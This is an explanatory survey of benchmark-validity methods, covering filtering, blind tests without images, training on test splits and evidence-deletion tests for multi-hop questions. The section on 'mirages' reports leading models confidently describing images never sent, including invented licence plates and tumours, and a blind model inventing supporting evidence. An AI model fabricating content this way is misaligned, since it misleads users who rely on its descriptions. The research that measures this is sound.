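A filter this loose admits questions that models nearly always get right. If each of the five models fails a question only once in 50 tries, the chance of at least one failure in 20 tries is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. This is less of a flaw here than it would be in Humanity's Last Exam, because this benchmark is meant to measure how reliably models succeed, including how often they fail on questions they usually get right.

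The filter still let in many bad questions. It left 315 families of five questions each. Four people answered the original question in each family, and the researchers dropped 64 families in which fewer than three of them got it right. They then audited the other 251 families and dropped 115 (46%) because of ambiguous wording, a wrong reference answer, trouble with the automatic grader, or variants that changed the task. Removing one more question per family left 544 questions in 136 families.

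The audit found surprisingly many faults, given that people had already tested the questions. The reviewer who graded the people's answers had blamed the question or its reference answer for only 4 of 248 mistakes. But people had seen only the original questions, and some of the faults were in variants. The audit also examined models' answers, which the first reviewer did not have. And a question can have two reasonable readings even if three out of four people choose the same one.

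Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four questions of a family correctly four times in a row. One person, working without a calculator or other tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, so people can also miss questions described as "easy for people."

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their filter selects for models' blind spots and that the scores don't measure how well models answer everyday questions. They add that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions, so they did not choose the questions to defeat those models. That weakens Phang and colleagues' objection but may not remove it. Of the seven models in the filter, three were from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, whose models got the two highest scores. If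 newer models repeat some of their predecessors' mistakes, the choice of filter may have helped OpenAI's models a little, though their lead could also be genuine.

### Filtering with part of the input

A full-input filter drops questions that a model answers correctly when given all the sources, which is the wrong test for a benchmark meant to require several of them. A model that finds a flag bearer in the table and his birthday in the text has done what the question asks, yet the filter drops the question. The filter also keeps a question whose answer can be guessed from the text alone if the model happens to guess wrong. HotpotQA's builders used such a filter and judged that it did not raise the share of multi-hop questions.

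A partial-input filter removes a question only if a model can answer it with some of the evidence missing. A text-only filter would drop the HybridQA question about a runner, whose biography is enough to answer it, but keep an equally easy question that needs the table. MuSiQue's filter hides the bridge entity to catch questions that can be answered without it, and builders of image benchmarks can filter with a model that isn't given the image.

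Filtering against a text-only model also concentrates errors much less than filtering against a full-input model. Suppose 50 of the same 1,000 candidates are wrong, and a text-only model fails 95% of the wrong ones and 80% of the sound ones, since most sound questions do need the table. The filter keeps 47.5 wrong questions and 760 sound ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to only 5.9%. This advantage depends on how many candidates have a shortcut. If a text-only model can answer most of the sound questions, the filter concentrates errors as a full-input filter does, and the builder is better off changing how the questions are written.

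Partial-input filtering drops some good questions because the model guessed the answers, and it misses patterns that appear only when the inputs are combined, like the code words that Feng and colleagues hid in pairs of sentences. Stronger models remember more and infer more from a fragment, so they will find shortcuts that the filter model missed, and builders will have to run the filter again.

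A builder can also filter too much. If every question has four options and the filter removes each question that a question-only model gets right, that model scores 0% on the rest, below the 25% expected from guessing. Anyone who knows this can rule out the model's choice and guess among the other three options, which gives 33%. Phang and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their filtered sets, where weak models scored below chance, perhaps because the filter had kept the items that contradict simple rules of thumb. With multiple-choice questions, a builder should therefore stop filtering when the partial-input model is down to chance. The problem hardly arises when the model has to write out an answer, because ruling out one of thousands of possible answers helps little.

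## Can models answer questions about images without seeing them?

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of testing a model on questions about images without showing it the images to VQA, a 2015 benchmark. VQA's builders reported how a model did with the questions alone. On Visual7W, another early benchmark, models given only the question and the answer options were competitive with models that also saw the image. For example, if most of the bananas in a benchmark are yellow, a model can usually answer a question about a banana's color correctly without the image.

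VQA v2, the 2017 revision, pairs questions with a second image that changes the answer. For example, a question might ask the colour of a man's umbrella, which is red in one photo and blue in the other. A question-only model has to give the same answer both times, so it gets at most one right. MuSiQue's answerable and unanswerable twins work the same way. But a partner image is much harder to find for a circuit diagram in an exam question than for a photo of an umbrella, and most later benchmarks instead use a blind test, in which a model answers with the images removed.

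### Removing the image, the question or both

A benchmark builder can also remove the question, or leave only the answer options. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran every multiple-choice question in four versions.

| Version | What the model gets | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Image, question, options | The model can do the task, by whatever route |
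| Text only | Question, options | Wording or general knowledge is enough |
| Image only | Image, options | The image and options make the question unnecessary |
| Options only | Options | The right option stands out |

Removing the image gives very different results from removing the question on PoVisLE, a benchmark of 2,366 questions about Polish culture and language. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the strongest models both ways. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B.

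| Type of question | Full input | No image | No question | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 65.9 | 29.1 | 56.0 | 0.4 |
| Yes/no | 83.9 | 54.2 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Open-ended | 64.5 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without the image, the model does little better than chance on yes/no questions and badly on open-ended ones. But it loses only ten points on multiple choice when it has the image and not the question. If a photo shows a castle and the options are four castles, a model can infer the question. However, the questions are meant to require several steps of reasoning, and a model that matches a picture to an option may skip some of them.

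Kołos and colleagues looked for this before releasing the benchmark. They gave 11 models the image and the options without the question, and reviewed any question that the models got right more than about 60% of the time. They also rewrote or dropped questions that models could answer without the image. The table shows scores on the questions that remained after both checks.

### Lucky answers and repeated tries

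The 0.4% for random answers comes from the scoring rule. Kołos and colleagues ask each multiple-choice question several times, shifting the options by one place each time, and count it as correct only if the model is right every time. With four options, a model that picks at random succeeds with probability (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%.

A blind model doesn't pick at random, however. If it chooses the same answer wherever that answer appears among the options, it is right every time or never. PoVisLE's multiple-choice questions have 4.3 options on average, so a blind model that consistently chose arbitrary answers would score about 23%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 24.0% without images, which is 60 times the random baseline but is no evidence that it used any knowledge to answer. Qwen's 29.1% is a little above what consistent but arbitrary choices would produce.

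Lucky guesses are rarer when questions require free-form answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) asks 522 such questions about images and videos that people can answer at a glance, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People got 93.1% right, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Without the images and videos, its score fell to 6.6%.

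That figure is an average over three tries per question. The blind model answered 67 questions correctly at least once (13%) but only 4 on all three tries (0.8%). Counting a question as solved after one success exaggerates what a model can do blind. A model that guesses at random among four options on each try has a 58% chance of at least one success in three tries, or 1 − (3/4)³, and a 1.6% chance of three successes.

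Luck can account even for the four questions that the model always got right. Suppose the blind model guessed between two answers on 77 of the 522 questions, with an even chance of being right, and failed all the others. It would get about 67 questions right at least once, as GPT-6 Astra did, and about 10 right on all three tries, more than the four it actually got. Guo and colleagues' examples are consistent with luck. On a question about whether a rower passed in front of or behind another boat, the model gave the right answer once and then changed it on the next two tries. On another, the blind model once correctly named the side on which a puck passed a player, though the same model with the video was wrong on all three tries.

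Some questions also contain part of their answer. One asks what recent process created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing. The blind model answered that it was a flash flood or mudflow and made up uprooted trees as evidence.

The 6.6% may be too low, because the system prompt for the blind run told the model not to guess if it lacked information. As with tables and texts, a fair blind test asks for a best guess. The instruction probably matters less here than on a multiple-choice benchmark, where any guess has a good chance of being right.

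### Training on the test questions

A blind test measures what a model can already answer without the image. It doesn't measure what a model could learn from regularities in the benchmark, which is what Brown and colleagues set out to find. Their method is cross-validation on the test set:

1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions, options and correct answers of four parts. They used Qwen2-7B, a small open model.
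3. Have it answer the fifth part, and repeat until every question has an answer from a model that did not train on it.
4. Compare the result with the same model's score before training.

For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability that the model gives to the right option. For questions with numerical answers, the model gets partial credit for coming close.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
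|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (sizes, counts and positions in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counts, depth and position in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains have questions generated from templates. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". CV-Bench often asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, and in 60 of the 64 questions where one of the objects is books, the books are closer. An untrained model has not learned these patterns. It scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, close to its 24.2 on MMStar, so the two would look equally sound in an ordinary blind test. Training added 13.6 points on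 the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

Even if a model never trains on the answers to other test questions, its developer may well train it on data from the same templates. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 such questions about other rooms and trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent progress in spatial understanding did not require the video.

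The size of the gains is less certain than the decimals suggest. CV-Bench's gain varied from about 13 to 18 points between runs. Several VSI-Bench questions can also be about the same room, so a model may use what it learns about the room from one question to answer another. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room in the same part of the data, the gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

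MMMU gave the opposite result. Training on its questions taught the small model almost nothing, yet GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. If every question had four options and GPT-4o guessed whenever it didn't know, it would have known the answer to about 36% of them, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.52. It may have known more, because Brown and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. They attribute most of its success without the images to knowledge from training rather than patterns in the benchmark. In their tests of one family of open models, using a larger language model raised the MMMU score by more than showing the images did.

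### What pruning achieved

The cross-validated model also scores how easily each question can be answered without the image, and a builder can remove the highest-scoring questions and repeat the procedure. This is AFLite's loop, run with a model that never sees the image. Brown and colleagues judged the result by the gap between a model's scores with and without vision, and compared each pruned set with one from which they had removed the same number of questions at random.

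But their best result came from filters they wrote by hand for each type of question, such as one that removed questions about objects close to the average size for their kind. The filters removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. For the LLaVA-Video model trained on the templates, the blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and the score with vision fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap grew from 12.4 points to 16.7, while removing questions at random left it at 12.4.

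An automatic version, which used a simpler classifier and removed questions within each question type, widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7. When it removed about a fifth of the questions regardless of type, the gap stayed at 12.4, close to the 12.2 after random removal.

The pruned set helps most with models that have learned the patterns. For LLaVA-Video before the extra training, the gap rose only from 10.8 to 11.0. The filters also changed what the benchmark measures, because they removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. For this reason, Brown and colleagues release the pruned set as a separate benchmark. They did not rerun their cross-validation on it, so it may contain new patterns.

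On MMMU, pruning did no better than removing questions at random. Brown and colleagues removed the 100 questions on which training had helped the text-only model most. The gap between a small open model's scores with and without images went from 6.7 to 7.5 points, while random removals of the same size gave gaps from 4.6 to 8.8. There was little to prune, because a model that answers from general knowledge doesn't need patterns in the other questions. The images raised this model's score by only about seven points, although MMMU is a benchmark of image understanding.

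### MMMU-Pro

MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, tested its questions on four language models that cannot process images, to filter out questions answerable from knowledge alone. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports that MMMU-Pro removed every question that at least three of the four solved. Requiring three correct answers protects good questions, since three models rarely guess the same question correctly by luck. But it keeps a question that only two of the four could answer without the image.

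The filter's result also depends on what the four models used for filtering knew. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos. Without them, each model kept 70% to 80% of its accuracy on average, and the share kept ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks. On every benchmark, every model scored more points without the images than the images added. MMMU-Pro was one of the six, so the models kept at least 60% of their accuracy on it without the images, despite the filter.

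These percentages overstate the models' knowledge because Asadi and colleagues divide the score without images by the score with images and don't allow for guessing. If a model scores 60% with images on a benchmark of yes/no questions, random guessing would score about 50% without them, and the model would seem to keep 83% of its accuracy. The medical benchmarks had the highest percentages, and one of them, VQA-RAD, contains many yes/no questions about X-rays and other scans. Guessing explains less in formats where a random answer is less likely to be right.

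Newer models score much higher with images. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8% on MMMU and, with tools, 84.6% on MMMU-Pro. It gives no scores without images, so the four-point difference between the two benchmarks is hard to interpret. The older models kept at least 60% of their MMMU-Pro accuracy without images. If GPT-5.6 Sol kept 60%, it would answer about half the questions correctly without the images.

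KMMMU, a Korean benchmark modelled on MMMU, used a different filter. Lee and colleagues started with about 68,000 exam questions and removed any that at least one of four models answered correctly with the image, which left 3,466. They then kept 627 that three more models all got wrong. On those, the best commercial model they tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 52.4%. Filtering with the image also removes questions answerable from the text alone, because a model that can answer a question without the image can usually answer it with the image too. However, this method has the drawbacks of any full-input filter.

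### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

Models often don't mention that an image is missing. Asadi and colleagues collected questions about images in 20 categories, sent them to models without the images, and counted how often a model described the missing image without any sign of doubt. They call such a description a mirage. The leading models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most did it 90% to 100% of the time. The descriptions included licence plate numbers and tumours.

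The wording of the prompt matters in a blind test. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy was markedly lower than when they sent the question as if an image were attached. A benchmark builder who uses the first prompt to look for questions with shortcuts will miss some of them, because that prompt makes the model more cautious than it would be in a normal evaluation with the images present.

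They also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. This repeats Brown and colleagues' finding about templates on a larger scale. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore possible without seeing the X-rays. The result doesn't show that the other models or the radiologists ignored the X-rays, since they had not trained on thousands of questions from the same source.

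Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage Probes* that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from cues in the text, and in the other, it forms a false image internally and answers from that. They tested this on two open models by training small classifiers on the models' internal activations to distinguish answers that probably relied on the image from answers that probably didn't. The classifiers did best on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain few clues, and worse on benchmarks with longer and more informative questions. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that cleaning up a benchmark's text will not remove mirages that come from false internal images.

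The two kinds are still a hypothesis, as they acknowledge, and the labels are rough. They counted an answer as a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. That would also include a model that looks at a scan and confirms what it would have guessed. The distinction may not matter much for the validity of a score, because whatever a model invents about a missing image must come from the question and the model's training, so a correct answer based on it still doesn't depend on the image.

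### An overall gap that no type of question shows

*CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has 1,863 questions built from Wikipedia articles and pictures of things like animals, buildings and paintings. The questions refer to images but are given as text only, and a system has to find the images and articles itself. A program linked the articles and pictures in a network, and a language model wrote a question for each small piece of it. Rules and a language model then checked that each question needed both text and images, but nobody removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone or the images alone.

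There are five types of question. A vision-to-text question describes how something looks and asks for a fact about it, or about something connected with it, as in "In which year did the architect of the church with the two green domes die?" A text-to-vision question starts from a fact and asks how something looks, as in "What colour is the roof of the church where this painter is buried?" A vision-to-text-to-vision question begins and ends with a picture. In a multi-image intersection question, several pictures lead to one shared fact, and an image-set question compares several pictures.

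Cai and colleagues gave GPT-4o the gold evidence for each question in four combinations. The table shows exact match.

| Type of question | No evidence | Texts only | Images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-to-text | 20.2 | 75.7 | 30.9 | 77.3 |
| Text-to-vision | 29.8 | 31.1 | 66.6 | 64.2 |
| Vision-to-text-to-vision | 37.2 | 39.4 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Multi-image intersection | 21.7 | 81.1 | 43.5 | 82.9 |
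| Image-set | 8.3 | 17.0 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| All questions | 24.3 | 49.8 | 50.2 | 66.1 |

In the last row, both sources together beat the better single source by about 16 points. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that the questions need both. But within each type, the second source adds at most 1.8 points, and it lowers the score for two types. The overall gap arises because texts are enough for some types and images for others. A model given only the better source for each type would average 65.5 over the five types, compared with 64.7 for a model given both. Li and colleagues' mixture of SQuAD and WikiSQL questions produced a gap for the same reason.

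This doesn't prove that the questions can be answered without one of their sources, because the model is given the gold evidence. In the question about the painter's church, the hard part is finding out from the articles which church it is. A model that receives the picture of that church can skip this step and read off the colour. Cai and colleagues explain the text-to-vision results the same way and call this problem an oracle shortcut. The explanation seems to apply to the vision-to-text questions as well, where the right article already identifies the church with the green domes. A better test would mix the gold picture with pictures of other churches, so that the model would need the articles to choose the right one, just as a fair text-only run on HybridQA supplies every linked passage.

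The experiments with real searches don't settle the question either. The systems that had to find their own evidence scored between 14.2% and 19.2%, below the 24.3% that GPT-4o got from memory. They rarely found all the evidence, and the irrelevant material they retrieved probably misled the model. A newer model would likely score higher than 24.3% from memory.

### Diagnosing single questions

Scores by type can still mix questions that need the image with questions that don't. Zhang and colleagues try to classify each question separately, using the four versions described earlier. Let p₀ be the probability that an average model is right with the options only, pᵥ with the image and options, pₜ with the question and options, and pᵥₜ with everything. They compute four numbers for each question:

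- redundant: min(pᵥ, pₜ) − p₀
- image is enough: pᵥ − max(pₜ, p₀)
- text is enough: pₜ − max(pᵥ, p₀)
- both needed: pᵥₜ − max(pᵥ, pₜ)

The largest number decides the label. One of their examples asks for the capital of Wyoming and includes a map with Wyoming highlighted. The options are Cheyenne and the capitals of three other states. With invented probabilities of 0.3, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.97, the four numbers are 0.5, −0.15, 0.15 and 0.02, so the question is labelled redundant, meaning that either the map or the question text alone is enough to pick Cheyenne.

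Zhang and colleagues estimate the probabilities with a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty and the ability of each of 14 models, instead of using raw success rates. They also give it a separate estimate of how the information about the answer is divided between image and text, so that the result depends less on which models took part.

The method was checked against human labels for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, including MMMU. Five people answered each question from the image and options alone, and five from the question and options alone. A source counted as enough if at least three of the five answered correctly. The method matched these labels for 61.3% of questions on average and 54.8% on MMMU. Comparing the models' raw success in the four versions matched them for 41.5%, and random labels for 25%.

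So even the best method mislabels about two in five questions, assuming the human labels are right, which they aren't always. Annotators had to choose an option even if they didn't know the answer. If five people all guess on a two-option question, a majority will pick the right answer half the time. With four options, this happens about 10% of the time. Some of the questions that people supposedly could answer from one source were therefore probably answered by lucky guesses, and this is most likely for two-option questions. The labels also depend on what the annotators knew.

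If the models in the pool read molecular diagrams badly, they will fail when given only the image, and a question that the diagram alone could answer may seem to need both sources. Zhang and colleagues therefore present their results as estimates. With an error rate of this size, the labels are more useful for choosing which questions a person should review than for removing questions automatically.

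A simpler way of pooling models finds more shortcuts than any single model does. In *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) studied the task of finding a picture among thousands, given another picture and a written change such as "show three bottles of soft drink". They ran 11 systems with only the picture and with only the text, and counted a query as having a shortcut if any system put the right picture in its top ten. One source was enough for between 32.2% and 83.6% of the queries, depending on the benchmark. On the benchmark with 83.6%, the best single system found shortcuts in 64.4% of the queries.

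After the queries with shortcuts were removed, annotators examined 4,741 of the rest and judged only 1,689 (35.6%) to be well formed. Most of the faulty ones were so vague that many pictures matched, but only one was marked correct. A partial-input filter raises the share of faulty queries only slightly when few queries have shortcuts, but here it had removed up to five sixths of a benchmark's queries. On the benchmark that lost the most, one system found the right picture for 70.1% of the original queries, 17.2% of those without shortcuts, and 24.1% of the well-formed queries without shortcuts.

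## Do the safeguards hold against current language models?

Benchmark builders tuned most of the older safeguards against models that had learned the task mainly from the benchmark's own training questions. If such a model answered correctly with a passage missing, it had probably found a clue in the remaining text. A current model may instead remember the answer even without the passage, because its training text includes Wikipedia and much of the rest of the web.

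The question-only model that Trivedi and colleagues trained for MuSiQue in 2021 scored 4.6 F1. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave newer models the questions from three benchmarks without any documents. The table gives exact match, a stricter measure than F1.

| Model, without documents | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 27 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26 | 28 | 12 |
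| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 33 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 35 | 27 |

Some correct answers on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA are lucky guesses, because both include comparison questions that name the two possible answers. MuSiQue has no comparison questions, so its scores are a better sign of recall. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o scores four times as high as the small Qwen model.

### Deleting one piece of evidence at a time

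In September 2026, Tao and colleagues, who work at Tencent and Peking University, measured how much of the evidence current models need. They took 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of four other collections, and had three models of 2026 answer each question under three conditions:

- with all the passages;
- with one piece of gold evidence deleted, once for each piece;
- with a similar amount of unrelated text deleted, as a control.

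Each deletion removed a whole gold paragraph on MuSiQue, but only the marked sentences in one paragraph on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA.

The behavioral necessity rate (BNR) is the average share of these deletions that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Let N be the number of questions that a model answers correctly with all the evidence. For each of these questions, let kᵢ be the number of deletions and fᵢ the number of deletions after which the answer is wrong. Then

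BNR = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ / kᵢ).

Suppose a model, given all the evidence, answers three of four questions correctly. The rate excludes the one it gets wrong. The first remaining question has two hops, and the model fails after one of the two deletions (1/2). The second has four hops, and the model fails after one of the four deletions (1/4). The third has two hops, and the model still answers correctly after both deletions (0). Each question counts equally, however many hops it has, so the rate is (0.5 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or 25%.

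The table gives averages over DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, in percent.

| Collection | BNR | Accuracy, all evidence | Accuracy, unrelated text deleted | Accuracy, one gold piece deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
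| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

Deleting unrelated text made almost no difference on the first three collections, so the losses there come from the missing evidence. The three models also have similar rates, for example from 25.2% to 28.9% on MuSiQue.

Skipping to the last hop, which MuSiQue was designed to prevent, can't explain a rate this low. A model that always skipped to the last hop and remembered nothing would fail only when the last paragraph was deleted, so its rate would be 1/2 on two-hop questions, 1/3 on three-hop questions and 1/4 on four-hop questions. Across the 790 questions (430 two-hop, 244 three-hop and 116 four-hop), that averages about 41%. The real models' rate was 27.4%, so they must often have answered correctly even without the paragraph that contains the answer.

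Each HotpotQA question has two pieces of gold evidence, so a rate of 16.6% means that an average of 0.33 deletions per question undid the answer. At least two thirds of the correct answers therefore survived both deletions. But this is weaker evidence of recall than the MuSiQue result, because the sentences left in the paragraph may still have contained the answer.

A model that still answers correctly after a gold paragraph is deleted may remember the answer, or it may work it out from other text that the builders failed to mark. On MuSiQue, for example, another paragraph sometimes repeats the fact in the gold one. Running the model without any passages would help tell the two explanations apart. If it still answers correctly, it probably remembers the answer, and if it answers correctly only when the other passages are present, it probably relies on them.

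### False chains of reasoning

The two collections with higher rates both add false chains of reasoning to existing questions. Bhuiya and colleagues built Plausible Distractors after finding that Jiang and Bansal's older fake documents no longer misled large language models. The new documents come in pairs that form a complete path to a wrong answer, whereas the older ones stood alone.

One HotpotQA question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games. The answer is 3,677, the seating of the Androscoggin Bank Colisée. The false path takes four steps to build:

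1. Split the question into two sub-questions, one asking for the arena and one for its seating. Tang and colleagues had already done this.
2. Have a program find a detail in a sub-question, other than the thing asked for, and change it. Here "home" becomes "playoff".
3. Have GPT-4 write a paragraph for each altered sub-question. One reports that the team played its playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena, and the other that Maple Leaf Arena holds 4,500 spectators.
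4. Put the two paragraphs in place of two of the eight distractors.

Both paths now lead from the team to an arena and then to a number, and only the word "home" distinguishes them. The paragraphs must not make the false answer correct, so Bhuiya and colleagues checked samples by hand for contradictions. They found none in 100 cases where the program had changed a name and 13 in the 132 cases where it had changed another word, and they discarded those 13.

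The false chains cut GPT-3.5's F1 from 77.2 to 52.7 and Llama-2-70B's from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4 lost 14 points when the context held four fake paragraphs. Llama-2-70B lost somewhat more points when the fake paragraphs formed a connected chain than when they were unconnected (15.6 versus 12.8), but GPT-3.5 lost slightly more when they were unconnected.

FalseCoTQA, a collection from 2025, also inserts false chains, which its builders ground in background knowledge. The audit used a version based on MuSiQue.

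The models of 2026 still got 87.8% of the Plausible Distractors questions right, so the false chains rarely mislead them while the true chain is complete. When a piece of gold evidence is removed, accuracy falls to 44.8%, a relative drop of 48.9%. The false chain is then the only complete path in the text, and a model told to answer from the passages may follow it even if it remembers the true answer. Part of the drop therefore comes from the false chain overriding recall. Even so, the drop is no larger than it would be for a model that reads only the last paragraph of a two-hop question.

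### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions with a method they call REALHOP, which changes three things. They illustrate the changes with a question about the museum that displays a manuscript by a man's son.

Invented names replace the real ones in the question, the evidence and the answer. The man becomes Evan Hale, his son's manuscript becomes *Winter Letters*, and the answer becomes Harbor Museum. Because nobody has written about these entities, a model can't recall the answer.

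The method also splits some facts into two premises, both of which are needed to establish the fact. For example, one sentence lists the manuscript *Winter Letters* under entry E7 of a catalogue, and another gives Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7, so no single sentence places the manuscript in the museum. At least half of the hops, including the last, are supposed to be split this way.

Finally, each hop gets a complete competing path to a wrong answer. Evan's nephew also wrote a manuscript, *Cedar Pages*, which West Museum displays. A reader who looks only for a manuscript in a museum finds two and has to use the word "son" to choose between them.

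Competing paths are either strict or flexible. A strict path departs from the question only at the hop it is meant to protect, while a flexible path may depart from it at a later hop instead. After the checks, every hop must still have at least one complete strict path.

Language models write the new sentences and insert them into the existing passages, leaving the original text in place. Programs and a language model then check that every planned fact is there and that each question still has only one correct answer. Tao and colleagues avoided the bias of adversarial filtering by not using deletion test results to choose questions. Two people examined 100 finished questions, and a third settled their disagreements. The reviewers rejected two questions, both because a pronoun referred to the wrong person.

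The average rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy with all the evidence fell but stayed between 68.5% and 83.5%, which left plenty of correct answers to test. The rise was almost the same, 67 to 70 points, on questions that a model answered correctly in both versions.

Part of this high rate is noise. Each condition was run once, and deleting unrelated text turned 7% to 10% of the correct answers wrong on the rebuilt questions, compared with 2% to 3% on the originals. But when the gold evidence was deleted, only about 6% of the correct answers on the rebuilt questions stayed correct. The difference between the shares of answers that the two deletions turned wrong grew from 21–23 percentage points on the original questions to 84–87 on the rebuilt ones, so noise explains little of the change.

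Tao and colleagues repeated the test with 81 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining information from several Wikipedia articles. FRAMES links each question to its articles but doesn't mark the hops, so a language model proposed a chain of hops and quoted a passage for each one. On the original questions, the three models got 97.5% to 98.8% right, with rates of 6.6% to 8.1%. On the rebuilt questions, they got 68.4% to 86.0% right, with rates of 88.9% to 89.9%.

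The low starting rates on FRAMES are harder to interpret than those on MuSiQue. Some of the hops the language model proposed may not have been necessary, and long articles often state a fact more than once. The 81 questions also exclude any whose answers have to be calculated, because the method can't rebuild them.

### Long documents

The third set, modelled on the multiple-choice benchmark LongBench v2, has 216 questions about documents of 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. Here the whole chain is fictional, and its facts are far apart in the document. Tao and colleagues tested 16 models on the original and new questions, and the table gives accuracy for six of the models. The open-ended scores are averages over three tries.

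| Model | LongBench v2 | New questions, open-ended | New questions, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 | 82.6 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.1 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.2 | 29.5 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 62.5 | 26.4 | 35.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.3 | 26.1 | 49.5 |

On LongBench v2, all 16 models score within 13.9 points of each other, and Gemini 3.5 Flash comes first. On the new questions in the same multiple-choice format, the range is 59.2 points. In the open-ended version, Gemini 3.5 Flash comes twelfth. The wider range doesn't show which ability separates the models, because the new questions require them both to search a long document and to connect what they find.

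The behavioral necessity rates on this set are 96.5% to 98.1%, but they are based on only the 58 to 89 questions (27% to 41%) that each of the three models in the deletion test answered correctly. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. A model that found the ends of four paths and picked one at random would be right 25% of the time. If it picked again after a deletion, it would usually be wrong, whether or not the deleted text mattered.

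Tao and colleagues also tested LongBench v2 with a cruder method that needs no marked evidence. Three times, they deleted a random continuous fifth of each document and had the models answer. If every question depended on one indispensable place in the text, each deletion would miss that place with probability 0.8, and about 51% (0.8³) of the correct answers would stay correct all three times. With several indispensable places, the share would be lower. The actual share was 75% to 82%. Many of these questions therefore have evidence in more than one place, or the models don't need the document for them. This isn't true of every long-document benchmark, since the same deletions lowered accuracy on Loong by 17 to 22 points.

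### Which change did the work

Tao and colleagues ran partial versions of the method on a sample of 80 MuSiQue questions to separate the effects of the changes. They first discarded seven faulty questions, and the table covers the other 73. One of the seven asked for the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father. All nine models in the test answered Mahmoud Mirza, but the reference answer was his brother. The older models include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and the current ones are the three from the audit.

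| Version of the questions | Accuracy, six older models | Accuracy, three current models | BNR, three current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and split facts | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| With flexible competing paths | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| With strict competing paths | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| With both kinds of path | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Inventing names and splitting facts more than doubled the rate but lowered the current models' accuracy by only two points. The models were given the evidence and could read it, whether or not they remembered the answer. Recall therefore added little to their scores on these questions, although it kept the deletion test from showing that the evidence was needed. The experiment changed names and split facts at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed.

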